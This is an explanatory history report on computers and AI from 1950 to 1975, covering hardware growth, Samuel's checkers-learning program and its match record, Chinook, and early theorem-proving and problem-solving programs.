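# Computing and Artificial Intelligence from 1950 to 1975: Checkers Programs, Medical Expert Systems and the Limits of Extrapolation

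## Computers from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. *The Seeds of Artificial Intelligence* (Freiherr, 1980), a booklet for the US National Institutes of Health, attributes this definition to Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the field's founders. The field is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the early 1950s a few programmers wrote programs that played checkers (draughts in Britain). By the mid-1970s research groups had programs that recommended antibiotics for serious infections or worked through a diagnosis in internal medicine. Some of these programs did as well as specialists in tests, but the best known, Stanford University's MYCIN, was never used in routine hospital work.

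Any forecast of AI based on its past has to account for the years from 1950 to 1975. Hardware improved at a rate that can be calculated, at least roughly. The programs' achievements are harder to state, because accounts of the period do not always make clear whether a program succeeded in a laboratory, in a trial or in daily work.

### The stored program

A computer's store, or memory, holds both the program, which is a list of instructions, and the data the program works on. *Early British Computers* describes how an addition instruction makes the processor fetch two quantities from the store, add them and return the answer to a designated location. The processor then takes the next instruction on the list.

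The first electronic machine to work in this way was a small prototype at the University of Manchester, known as the Baby, which ran its first program on 21 June 1948. Our Computer Heritage's *Systems Architecture of the Ferranti Mark I and Mark I\* computers* (2024) describes its design. The store held 32 words of 32 bits each (a bit is a single 0 or 1, and a word is the group of bits that a machine handles as a unit). Each instruction was a word, in which three bits selected one of seven operations and thirteen more gave an address in the store. There was no operation for addition, so to add *a* and *b*, a programmer had to load the negative of *a*, subtract *b*, store the result, −(*a* + *b*), and then load the negative of that. Another operation skipped the next instruction if the current result was negative. This test lets a program do different things in different circumstances, and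 a game-playing program needs little more from the hardware than the ability to repeat such steps many thousands of times.

Because the instructions are stored in memory as numbers, a new task requires a new list of instructions but no rewiring. The engineering firm Ferranti turned the Manchester design into a product, the Ferranti Mark 1, and delivered the first one in February 1951. It was the first general-purpose computer on the market, according to the University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1*. According to a 1951 estimate reprinted in The Engineer's *The world's first general purpose computer*, it could do 600 multiplications of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, about a day's work for a person with a desk calculator.

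*Programming ENTER* (Link, 2012) describes a draughts program of over a thousand instructions that Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher, wrote for the Mark 1. The machine's fast store had 256 words of 40 bits, each holding two instructions, so it could fit at most 512 instructions, with no room left for data. The rest of a long program had to stay on a slower magnetic drum until the machine needed it.

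### Three ways to make a switch

A computer consists of switches that turn other switches on and off. When it adds two bits, for instance, it must carry a 1 only if both bits are 1. Two switches in series can compute this carry because they pass current only when both are on. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits all perform this switching.

In a vacuum tube (called a valve in Britain), a heater drives electrons off a metal cathode and a positively charged anode attracts them across the vacuum, producing a current. A wire grid stands between the cathode and the anode, and a negative enough voltage on it turns the electrons back. *The Construction and Operation of the Manchester University Computer* (Pollard and Lonsdale, 1953) describes how Ferranti's engineers ran the tubes with only two recognized states, "on" and "off", and made the grid at least 15 volts negative to guarantee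 "off".

The tubes' heaters used a lot of power. In the Manchester machine they drew about 1,300 amperes at 6.3 volts, or about 8 of the 25 kilowatts the whole computer used. The machine filled two bays, each about 5 metres long and 2.7 metres high, and had about 4,070 tubes by Pollard and Lonsdale's count (Our Computer Heritage gives about 3,600 for the model). Tubes also wore out. Over 61 weeks the engineers logged 343 faults in 3,791 hours of operation, or one every 11 hours, and each took an average of 1.6 hours to fix. Tubes accounted for nearly half of the faults analysed.

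Memory was also unreliable. The Mark 1 and its American contemporary, the IBM 701, both stored bits as charged spots on the faces of cathode-ray tubes, like those in television sets. The charge leaked away, so the machine had to keep rewriting it. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a checkers program for the 701, also worked on its memory, and the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel* credits him with raising the average time between failures to half an hour.

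A transistor is a switch made from a small piece of solid germanium or silicon with three terminals. A weak electrical signal at one terminal controls whether a larger current passes between the other two. A transistor needs no heater or vacuum, so it is smaller and cooler than a tube and lasts far longer. IBM introduced transistors to its line of large scientific machines with the 7090, a redesign of the tube-based 709. The web page *IBM 709 and 7090/7094* gives the 709's speed as 42,000 additions a second. The Computer History Museum's *IBM 7094 Computer* gives a figure of 250,000 a second for the 7094, an improved 7090 from 1962. Part of that sixfold gain came from faster memory. By then IBM had replaced cathode-ray tube memory with magnetic cores, tiny rings that store a bit in the direction of their magnetism and keep it without rewriting.

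Engineers still had to wire transistors together one at a time. An integrated circuit, or chip, removes much of that labour because the manufacturer forms many transistors and their connections on a single piece of silicon in one photographic process. A chip with dozens of transistors costs little more to make than one with a few. Chips also need far fewer soldered joints, each of which might fail. Many AI laboratories used PDP-10 computers made by Digital. The company's first 36-bit processor built from integrated circuits, the KI10, went into customers' machines from 1972.

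One of those customers was SUMEX-AIM, a computer facility at Stanford's medical school that the National Institutes of Health funded and reserved for AI research in medicine. Stanford University's *SUMEX Annual Report* (1975) records only one problem with the KI10 processor in a year, but disks, memory units, a network interface and new software all caused crashes. Unplanned downtime ranged from 19 to 73 hours a month between August 1974 and March 1975.

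Memory had meanwhile become much cheaper, although SUMEX still used magnetic cores rather than chips. Core memory for the 7090 and 7094 cost about a dollar a bit, according to computer-history.info. In 1974 Stanford paid $63,754 for a unit of 65,536 words of 36 bits, or less than three cents a bit.

### Four machines compared

AI programs ran on all four machines in the table. Additions per second is a crude measure of a computer because it leaves out the time spent moving data and waiting for disks, but it is available for all four. The Mark 1 figure follows from an addition time of 1.2 milliseconds. For the KI10, *Digital Equipment DECsystem-10* (Datapro Research Corporation, 1975) gives an addition time of 1.5 microseconds. The memory figure for the 701 comes from *IBM Announces the 706 Electrostatic Storage Unit For the 701* (History of Information), and the details of the 7094's construction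 and price come from *IBM 7094* (Mak).

| Machine | Switching parts | Main memory | Additions per second | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferranti Mark 1 (1951) | About 4,070 vacuum tubes | 256 words of 40 bits, on cathode-ray tubes | About 830 | Pollard and Lonsdale; Our Computer Heritage |
| IBM 701 (1952) | Vacuum tubes | 2,048 words of 36 bits, on cathode-ray tubes | Over 16,000 | IBM; History of Information |
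| IBM 7094 (1962) | Transistors | 32,768 words of 36 bits, in magnetic cores | 250,000 | Computer History Museum; Mak |
| PDP-10 with KI10 processor, at SUMEX-AIM (1974) | Integrated circuits | 262,144 words of 36 bits, in magnetic cores | About 667,000 | Datapro; Stanford University |

Between the Mark 1 and the SUMEX machine, the time for an addition fell from 1,200 microseconds to 1.5, a factor of 800. The base-2 logarithm of 800 is about 9.6, so addition speed doubled about 9.6 times in 23 years, or once every 2.4 years. Main memory, counted in bits, grew about 920-fold and doubled at almost the same pace.

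That doubling time depends heavily on where the series begins. From the 701, which was only a year or two younger than the Mark 1, speed grew 42-fold in 22 years, or one doubling every four years. The 701 was twenty times as fast as the Mark 1, although both used vacuum tubes. The Mark 1 passed the bits of a number through its circuits one after another, ten microseconds apart, whereas the 701 worked on all 36 bits of a word at once.

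The last step in the table, an increase of less than threefold in twelve years, by contrast understates how much computers improved. The 7094 was IBM's most powerful scientific computer in 1963, and a typical system cost $3,134,500. The prices in Stanford's equipment list add up to about $970,000 for everything at SUMEX, including terminals and network connections. Additions per second per dollar therefore rose eight- to ninefold, before correcting for inflation. The fastest machines of the mid-1970s were much faster than SUMEX, but medical AI researchers worked on computers of the SUMEX class.

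### Moore's law

The best-known statement about the growth of computing concerns the number of components on a chip, not the speed or price of computers. Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made it in an article in the magazine *Electronics* in April 1965. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the chip and its packaging more thinly, but each extra component raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a certain number of components, which Moore put at about 50 in 1965. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, which is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024, from a starting point of about 64.

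In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revisited his forecast and attributed the growth to larger chips, finer features and layouts that wasted less of the surface. He thought designers had nearly exhausted the gains from layout, and he predicted that by about 1980 the number of components on a chip would double every two years instead of every year.

"Moore's law" can mean either rate, so the term is ambiguous without a date. Both versions count components on a chip. A chip with twice as many components does not necessarily run twice as fast, and the count does not measure how well a program plays checkers or diagnoses disease. Chips also explain rather little of the speed-up between 1951 and 1975. Additions per second grew 300-fold from the Mark 1 to the 7094, and neither machine was built from chips.

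### One computer, many users

Any one researcher in 1975 also had less computing power at hand than the raw speed of 667,000 additions a second suggests, because SUMEX was a time-sharing system. Many people used it at once, each at a terminal with a keyboard, and the processor switched among their jobs quickly enough that each person seemed to have their own computer. MIT had shared an IBM 7090 in this way in the 1960s. Time-sharing works because people are slow to respond. Stanford University observed that users pause to think about the computer's output, so the number of people connected can be several times the number waiting for the processor at any moment.

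The operating system kept jobs from interfering with one another in two ways. It divided memory into pages of 512 words and moved them between the main memory and a fast disk, so the jobs in progress could together need more space than the main memory had. It also assigned each user a percentage of the processor's time. Users who exceeded their share dropped in priority behind the others, and the system cancelled these penalties every 90 seconds.

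On one Monday in May 1975, activity peaked at about 31 jobs, and the queue for the processor reached nearly eight. If eight jobs shared the KI10 equally, each would get about 83,000 additions a second, a third of what a single user of a 7094 could have had in 1962. This rough calculation ignores the system's own overhead, but the medical projects were already complaining about slow responses at busy hours.

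Researchers outside Stanford could use SUMEX remotely through TYMNET, a commercial network, or the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department had built for its research contractors. Before the TYMNET connection was ready, Stanford leased four telephone lines to the east coast for up to $6,000 a month. TYMNET carried up to twice as many simultaneous users at one-half or one-third of the price. By May 1975 nine approved projects shared the machine, among them MYCIN, a diagnosis project called DIALOG and a group at Rutgers University in New Jersey. A physician with a terminal, a telephone and a password could try some of their programs from the office.

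### Demonstrated, tested, in routine use

The "state of AI" in a given year looks quite different depending on whether one means programs that people had tried or programs they depended on. This report therefore distinguishes three levels of achievement. A program is *demonstrated* once it has run successfully on examples somebody chose, *tested* once somebody has compared it with people on new cases, and *in routine use* once people rely on it in their ordinary work.

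Suppose a laboratory writes a program to read handwritten postcodes. The programmers demonstrate it if they show visitors twenty envelopes that it reads correctly. They test it if they take a thousand envelopes from the mail, give the same ones to the program and to experienced clerks, and count the mistakes each makes. It reaches routine use when a post office sorts the night's mail with it and the clerks have gone on to other work. A program can make fewer mistakes than the clerks in the test and never reach routine use, perhaps because the machine costs too much or jams on thick envelopes, and a post office can install a program that nobody has properly tested.

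Writers of the time used less precise terms. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, reviewed the field for the Defense Department's research agency, and Stanford appended extracts from his review to its 1975 report. He conceded that the field had only "demonstration programs" for understanding English. The body of the same report lists MYCIN among the "working AI systems" that guests could use. "Working" here meant that a visiting doctor could log in and run the program, which on its own is evidence only of a demonstration.

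## Checkers programs: search, evaluation and learning

In 1950 no computer played checkers, though a few special-purpose machines had played simpler games. Around 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a device that won the chess ending of king and rook against a lone king, and in 1940 Westinghouse exhibited a machine for Nim, in which two players take turns removing objects from piles. Each machine followed a built-in rule that produces a good move in every position. For Nim the rule is a short calculation in binary arithmetic. Nobody has found a comparable rule for checkers or the full game of chess.

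Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne worked out the instructions for a chess program, Turochamp, in 1948, but they had no computer that could run it. In 1952 Turing played a game against his colleague Alick Glennie by following the instructions with pencil and paper, and Turochamp lost. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a general design for a chess program but had no finished program. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a computer could look some moves ahead, give each position it reached a number, and work back from the numbers to choose a move.

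Working programs followed within about two years. Christopher Strachey had coded his draughts program by May 1951 for the Pilot ACE, a computer at the National Physical Laboratory outside London. According to History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games*, the program ran out of memory when it was first run there on 30 July 1951, and Strachey had rewritten it for the larger Manchester computer by about October. The surviving papers that Link used include sample games and are dated June and July 1952, so the program was playing complete games by that summer at the latest.

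Dietrich Prinz, Ferranti's head of programming, had a chess program running on the Ferranti Mark 1 in November 1951. The computer was not powerful enough for a full game, according to the Computer History Museum's *Ferranti Mark I computer*, but the program could find the best move when checkmate was two moves away. It did not need to evaluate unfinished positions, because it only had to check whether each line of play ended in checkmate within two moves.

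Arthur Samuel had started before Strachey or Prinz. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled that in the late 1940s he was at the University of Illinois, which had set aside $110,000 for a computer, too little for the one he and his colleagues wanted. They hoped to build a cheaper one and do something spectacular with it. A world championship match in checkers was due in nearby Kankakee the next spring, and Samuel planned to have a machine ready to beat the new champion when it ended. "How naive can one be?" he later asked. He wrote the program for a computer that did not exist, inventing its instructions as he needed them, and left for IBM in 1949 with "a checker program of sorts" that had never run.

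Sources differ on when Samuel's checkers program first ran, partly because there were several versions. Samuel wrote the first working version for the IBM 701 in 1952, according to his paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). In the 1983 talk, he said the program first ran on the experimental model of the 701 but gave no date. He recoded it for the faster IBM 704 in about 1954 and finished the first version that could learn in 1955.

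### Search, evaluation and minimax

All of these programs used *search*. They generated possible moves, the possible replies to each, and the replies to those, then examined the resulting positions. A program that could search to the end of every possible game would play perfectly, but Shannon calculated that chess has far too many possible games for this. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply offer about 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game has about 40 such pairs. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) gives the total as 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations.

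Checkers is a smaller game but still far too large to search completely. Samuel estimated that doing so would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries even on a hypothetical computer that could consider three billion a second. The 704 he used took 1.5 milliseconds to make a move on its internal board and at least 2.4 milliseconds to evaluate the result. It could therefore handle about 250 positions a second at best, less than one ten-millionth of the hypothetical computer's rate.

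Many sequences of moves lead to the same arrangement of pieces, so there are far fewer positions than sequences. Gabel (2019), in seminar slides that borrow the title of Samuel's paper, puts the number of positions at about 10^20. At 250 positions a second, the 704 would have needed about 13 billion years to look at each one once.

A program therefore has to stop searching long before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. An *evaluation function* is a formula that scores how good a position is for one player. Shannon's example for chess counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, and then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. A king counts 200, which outweighs everything else on the board, so the formula covers checkmate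 without a special rule.

To choose a move, the program must consider the opponent's possible replies as well as the numbers. Suppose the program can make move A or move B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The program evaluates the four resulting positions from its own point of view.

| Program's move | Value after each possible reply | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 or −1 | −1 |
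| B | 1 or 2 | 1 |

The best position, worth 3, comes after move A, but a competent opponent would answer A with the reply worth −1. *Minimax* means choosing the move that leaves the program best off after the opponent's best reply. That reply leads to −1 after A and 1 after B, so the program plays B. In a deeper search, the program applies the same rule repeatedly, working back from the far end of the tree of moves. It takes the lowest number where the opponent is to move and the highest where the program is to move, until it has one number for each move it could make now.

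Shannon distinguished two kinds of program by how they limit the search. A Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, while a Type B program follows only the promising moves, but further. A Type B program also avoids stopping in the middle of an exchange of pieces, because a player who has just captured something may appear to be ahead but lose that advantage on the next move.

### How Samuel's program chose a move

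Samuel put much of his effort into making the program fast. Checkers uses 32 squares of the board, and a word on the 704 had 36 bits, so a single word could record which squares held a given kind of piece. He numbered the squares so that a move forward to the right always adds 4 to the square's number and a move forward to the left adds 5. To find the moves to the right, the program took a word with a 1 for every empty square, shifted it four places, and kept only the 1s that coincided with its own pieces. The remaining 1s marked every piece that could make such a move. This took four instructions, however many pieces were on the board.

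The depth of the search varied. A *ply* is one move by one side, and at the start of a game the program looked at least three plies ahead. It then evaluated the position, unless a capture had just taken place, the next move was a capture, or one side could offer an exchange. From the fifth ply on, it continued only if the next move was a capture, and it always stopped at the twentieth because it ran out of memory. These long lines added relatively little computation, because a checkers player who can capture must do so, which leaves few alternatives to search. Samuel usually limited the program to about 30 seconds a move.

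For the evaluation function he used a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each *f* is a feature of the board, measured as the difference between the two sides, and each *w* is a weight for that feature's importance. Mobility, for example, is the number of squares to which a side can move. Other features count men on the central squares, or squares that a piece could enter only to be captured for nothing. In an invented example, the weights are 10 for a piece, 2 for a unit of mobility and 3 for a central square. If the program is one piece behind but has four more squares to move to and one more man in the centre, the position scores −10 + 8 + 3 = 1, so the program would give up a piece to reach it.

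Samuel set one part of the formula himself and never let the program change it. This part rewarded having more pieces than the opponent, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. It defined the program's task. Samuel pointed out that if he reversed its sign, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

The version he described eight years later could look much further ahead using *alpha-beta pruning*, a way of skipping moves that cannot affect the choice. In the small tree above, suppose the program searches B first and finds that it guarantees at least 1. It then turns to A and finds the reply worth −1. It can drop A without looking at the other reply, because the first already makes A worse than B. The program still plays B, as it would after a full search. If it had started with A, it would have had to examine all four positions.

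Pruning therefore saves much more when the program examines good moves first. Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, calculated the saving for a game with eight legal moves in each position. A ten-ply search without pruning covers 8^10 positions (about a billion) and would take more than 1,000 hours. With pruning and perfect ordering, it covers about 66,000 and takes five minutes. Perfect ordering would require already knowing the best moves, so the program used a short preliminary search to estimate the order. Because of forced captures, checkers offers about six moves in an average position. Pruning alone reduced the effective number to about four, and pruning with the best ordering Samuel had found reduced it to 2.6.

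IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits Samuel with introducing alpha-beta pruning. His 1959 description of the program does not mention it, and in 1967 he credited John McCarthy and his students at MIT with naming the method and studying it extensively.

Samuel also let the program discard moves that looked poor after the preliminary search. This risked rejecting good moves, because checkers players often sacrifice a man and recover it several moves later with a better position, and a short search reaches only the loss. He tried several ways to avoid discarding such moves, but most used too much computer time to be worth keeping.

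### Learning by rote

Samuel refused to supply the program with standard openings, although they could have made it stronger. He wanted to learn whether a machine could improve through experience, and checkers was a convenient way to test this.

Samuel's first method was to store positions. If the program always looks three plies ahead and saves every position that comes up in play with the score its search produced, a three-ply search in a later game may end at one of these positions. The saved score already accounts for three further plies, so the program gets the benefit of a six-ply search in the time of a three-ply one. It saves the new score too, and a third game can build on that.

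Several early attempts failed because the program scored a quick win no higher than a slow one. Two kings against one is nearly always a win. If a program has stored all such positions as wins, even moves that waste time lead to a winning position, and it may never finish the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking each score slightly toward zero for every ply between it and the present position, so that near wins and distant losses scored better.

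Storage was also a constraint, so the program gave each saved position an "age", which it raised at regular intervals and halved whenever it used the position. It deleted any position whose age reached a limit. By 1959 the magnetic tape held about 53,000 positions.

With this method and a simple evaluation function of four terms, the program learned to play a very good opening and to recognize most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, because so many positions are possible at that stage that the same one seldom comes up twice. Samuel estimated that the tape would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve the middle game substantially. He rated the program a "better-than-average novice, but definitely not" an expert.

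### Learning the weights through self-play

The second method kept only general lessons, in the form of better weights, and did not store positions. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights for the next game. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change made in case small adjustments could no longer improve Alpha's play.

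To adjust its weights, the program had to detect errors in its evaluations, but it had only the same evaluation function to check them with. Samuel got around this by using the search. A score from looking several moves ahead is usually more accurate than a direct evaluation of the board, even with the same formula, because the search has already taken the coming captures into account. So Alpha compared its earlier evaluation of a position with the score that a search produced after the next moves. If the first score was 2 and the second was 6, the formula had rated the position too low, and the features that had raised the first score probably deserved more weight.

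The program did not act on a single comparison. For each feature it kept a running figure, *C*, for how often the feature had pointed in the same direction as the error:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here *s* is 1 if the feature's contribution and the error had the same sign and −1 if they had opposite signs. *N* rose in steps from 16 to at most 256 as the feature was used more, so that a few unusual games could not outweigh a long record. The features with the highest *C* then received the largest weights. After 42 games in a later series, a feature with a *C* of 0.45 had about a thousand times the weight of one with 0.19.

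If the only goal were to make early and late scores agree, a program could achieve it perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Keeping the weight on piece advantage fixed prevented this.

Samuel supplied 38 features besides piece advantage. The program used 16 at a time and regularly exchanged the least useful one for another from the reserve list. In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, but the learning was erratic. At least 20 features had the largest weight at some point, and poor moves by the opponent often led the program to treat a sound evaluation as mistaken. Samuel made it react less when a position turned out better than it had estimated than when it turned out worse, and had it bring in new features a quarter as often. In the next series Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4 of the first 28 games. He warned that the two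 sets of figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had temporarily stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights.

The two kinds of learning had almost opposite effects on play. The version that adjusted its weights soon played a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead. But its openings stayed weak, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner. Adjusting weights is useful when positions are too varied to recur, while storing positions helps when play follows known paths or the reward for a good move comes much later.

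This work took a lot of computer time, and IBM did not like its engineers to spend working hours on checkers. Samuel got computer time by offering his program as a test for new machines, since it could run continuously. The crews who tested the 704s let him use up to four at once from eleven at night until seven in the morning, in return for reports on how the machines ran.

Samuel's 1959 paper opens by claiming that a computer can learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The claim is true but sets a low standard, because Samuel, who wrote the program, described himself in 1967 as "not a very good checker player".

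### Learning from master games

By 1967 Samuel had moved to Stanford and was training the program on records of games between masters. For each of about 250,000 positions stored on tape, the program rated all the legal moves, compared its ratings with the master's move, and adjusted its evaluation function. Because this needed almost no search, the program processed 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

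These records also gave him a measure of progress that did not depend on an opponent. If *L* is the number of alternative moves that the program rates below the master's move, and *H* the number that it rates equal or higher, the measure is

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when as many alternatives rate above or level with the master's move as below it. The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves. In other words, it put about 63 percent of the alternatives below the master's choice.

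Samuel thought that the weighted sum was part of the problem. It gives each feature a fixed weight regardless of the others, but control of the back row, for example, may matter a great deal in one kind of position and little in another. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, suggested using tables instead. If five features can each favour one side, the other or neither, there are 3^5, or 243, possible combinations, and a table can hold a separate value for each. Samuel grouped related features into small tables and fed their results into further tables. After about 175,000 moves, the new method reached a score of 0.48, meaning that it ranked 74 percent of the alternatives below the master's move. He estimated that it would choose an acceptable move 64 percent of the time without any search.

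The program still could not invent a feature, so Samuel had to supply the list. He drew partly on advice from the best players in the world, but in his experience they were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". He wrote that getting the program to find its own features was still as far off as it had been in 1959. Masters also complained that the program never stuck to a plan, because it treated every position as a new problem. Samuel's one attempt to give it something like a strategy was a disappointment. In 1983 he was embarrassed to see how much space a new handbook of AI gave to his old experiments, which he thought others should have superseded long before.

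### The matches

The public saw the program on television on 24 February 1956. According to Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later led his own checkers project, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a showing for shareholders and predicted that it would raise the company's stock by fifteen points, which it did. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints Schaeffer's history of the matches.

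In 1961, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were collecting papers on AI for a book and asked Samuel for one with an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel arranged for the program to play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, in 1962. The program won, and the game made it famous. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players", but Schaeffer found that he did not win the state title until 1966 and had not played in the leading tournaments.

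Neither side played like a strong player. On his sixteenth move Nealey took the last man off his back row, which allowed the program to get a king for nothing. Until then the game had been a draw, according to an analysis with Schaeffer's program. Nine moves later Samuel's program made a bad mistake that gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it. Samuel's notes describe the mistake as a masterstroke, and Nealey wrote that the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep".

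The rematch took more than five months. Nealey typed his moves on postcards and mailed them to IBM's laboratory, where a 7094 took about a minute on average to compute each move. Schaeffer writes that Nealey won one of the six games and drew five, while the historian Jack Copeland reports six straight losses for the program. Schaeffer's version is better supported, because Samuel's 1967 paper also gives five draws and one loss for the program.

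| Opponent | Date | Games | Program's result | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Nealey | 1962 | 1 | 1 win | University of Alberta |
| Robert Nealey | 1963 | 6, by mail | 5 draws, 1 loss | Samuel; University of Alberta |
| Walter Hellman, world champion | 1965 or 1966 | 4 | 4 losses | Samuel; University of Alberta |
| Derek Oldbury, Hellman's challenger | 1966 | 4 | 4 losses | University of Alberta |
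| K. D. Hanson, Pacific Coast champion | By 1967 | 2 | 2 losses | Samuel |

Hellman and Oldbury played the program because IBM had made those games a condition of sponsoring their championship match. Samuel dates the four games against Hellman to 1965 and mentions a fifth, played hurriedly over the board, that ended in a draw. IBM now calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record "mixed", though the results in the table are worse than that word suggests.

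A single win is very weak evidence of strength. If a program has a one-in-ten chance of beating a certain player in any one game, it has a 52 percent chance of winning at least once in seven games (1 − 0.9^7), and a newspaper that reports only the win will make the program look like the stronger side. The book also presented the 1962 game as the program's best, so readers saw a selected example. The game counts as a demonstration by the definitions used here, even though the opponent was human.

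The full set of results is a test of the program's strength. In seven games with Nealey the program won one, lost one and drew five, so it was about as good as he was. It lost all eight of the games that Schaeffer counts against Hellman and Oldbury. Samuel kept changing the program between matches, so any rating is approximate, but it played at roughly the level of a good state player, far below the champions. Samuel himself wrote in 1967 that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

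### How checkers came to seem solved

The public remembered the win, and Schaeffer collected statements from the following years that treated checkers as finished, or nearly so. In 1965, about a year before the eight losses, the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that the game would soon be completely decidable. *Science News* reported in 1975 that computers could handle checkers by "looking all the way to the end of the game". "Computers became unbeatable in checkers several years ago," according to *Omni* magazine in 1979. A popular book on the brain published that year called champions foolhardy for challenging an improved version of Samuel's program.

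None of these writers could have based the claim on a match against a leading player, because the program had lost those matches. The confusion probably came partly from checkers' reputation as an easy game. Checkers has far fewer positions than chess, so it is easy to assume that it is simple enough to solve.

Schaeffer blames the myth for leading researchers to move to chess and largely ignore checkers, the simpler game, for over 25 years, though chess had attractions of its own and would have drawn researchers away in any case. Canada's main science funding agency had rejected his application to use checkers for AI research, and at a conference in 1992 he asked one of its members why. The man began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" This is one conversation, reported by the disappointed applicant, and it does not prove that the agency's committee had the same reason. It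 does show that somebody close to funding decisions believed the myth three decades after the game with Nealey.

### Chinook and the solution of 2007

Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had started work on their program, Chinook, in 1989. It played two championship matches against Marion Tinsley, who won every tournament he entered from 1950 to 1994. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that in 1992 Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and they drew 33, and that in 1994 they drew the first six games before Tinsley withdrew because he was ill. An X-ray had revealed a lump on his pancreas, according to *How Checkers Was Solved*. The forfeit made Chinook the first program to win a human world championship, and Tinsley died seven months later.

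Chinook lost the 1992 match, but the match is a far better measure of a program's playing strength than the 1962 game, because there was no doubt about how good the opponent was. Counting a draw as half a point, Chinook scored 18.5 points out of 39, or 47 percent, against the strongest player in the world.

Like Samuel's program, Chinook used minimax search, but by the second match it looked at least 19 plies ahead, whereas Samuel's had started from three. It had a library of 60,000 opening positions and a database with the outcome of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion in total. The database served the same purpose as Samuel's memory tape, but it held exact results instead of estimates. When the search reached a position in the database, the program did not need an evaluation function to score it.

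Schaeffer concluded that a program could play superbly with very little knowledge of the game if it searched enough. One objection is that Samuel wanted to find out how learning works, and a program that wins by calculation contributes little to that. American Scientist argues that this objection is hard to defend, because brute-force search proved useful in bioinformatics and other fields, while programs modelled on human thinking had achieved less by 2012.

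In 2007 the Alberta group solved checkers by proving that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. This is a *weak* solution, which establishes the result from the starting position and a way for each side to secure it. A *strong* solution would give the right move in every legal position, including those that only bad play would produce. To show that one side can hold the draw, the proof needs only one adequate move for that side at each turn, whatever the opponent plays. The endgame database, which by then covered nearly 40 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, reduced the remaining work. The group could therefore finish the proof without the complete exploration that Samuel had ruled out in 1959.

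## What artificial intelligence could do in 1975

By 1975 AI researchers had also written programs that proved theorems, answered questions in English, steered a robot and worked out the structures of molecules. Two leading members of the field assessed this work. Feigenbaum wrote a review, dated May 1975, for the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which paid for much of the research. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, drafted an article for general readers in 1974 and followed it in April 1975 with a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975).

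Feigenbaum counted the field's basic idea, that a computer can carry out the symbolic steps of reasoning, among "the great intellectual achievements of Science". McCarthy thought several useful applications were within reach, but he called progress in theory "disappointingly slow" and compared the field to genetics before the discovery of DNA's structure. He thought much of the current work was misdirected.

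McCarthy and Feigenbaum both overrated checkers programs. McCarthy wrote that the best program played at master level, and Feigenbaum wrote that only the country's top few players could beat it, but Samuel had reported in 1967 that his own program could not outplay masters. The first two accounts are therefore better evidence of what kinds of program existed than of how well they performed.

### From general search to knowledge

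Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, calls the Logic Theorist the first AI program, though the draughts and checkers programs had run earlier. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed it, and students acted it out with cards at the end of 1955, before it ran on a computer. It proved theorems in elementary logic from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The program worked backward from the theorem, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that would imply it, and then tried to prove whatever that step left unproved.

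Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, separated the method of solving problems from the subject of the problem, so that the same method could be used on different subjects. In this method, called *means-ends analysis*, the program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Suppose a parcel is in London and the goal is to have it in Edinburgh. The difference is the parcel's location, which a train could change, but the parcel is not yet at the station, so getting it there becomes a new goal.

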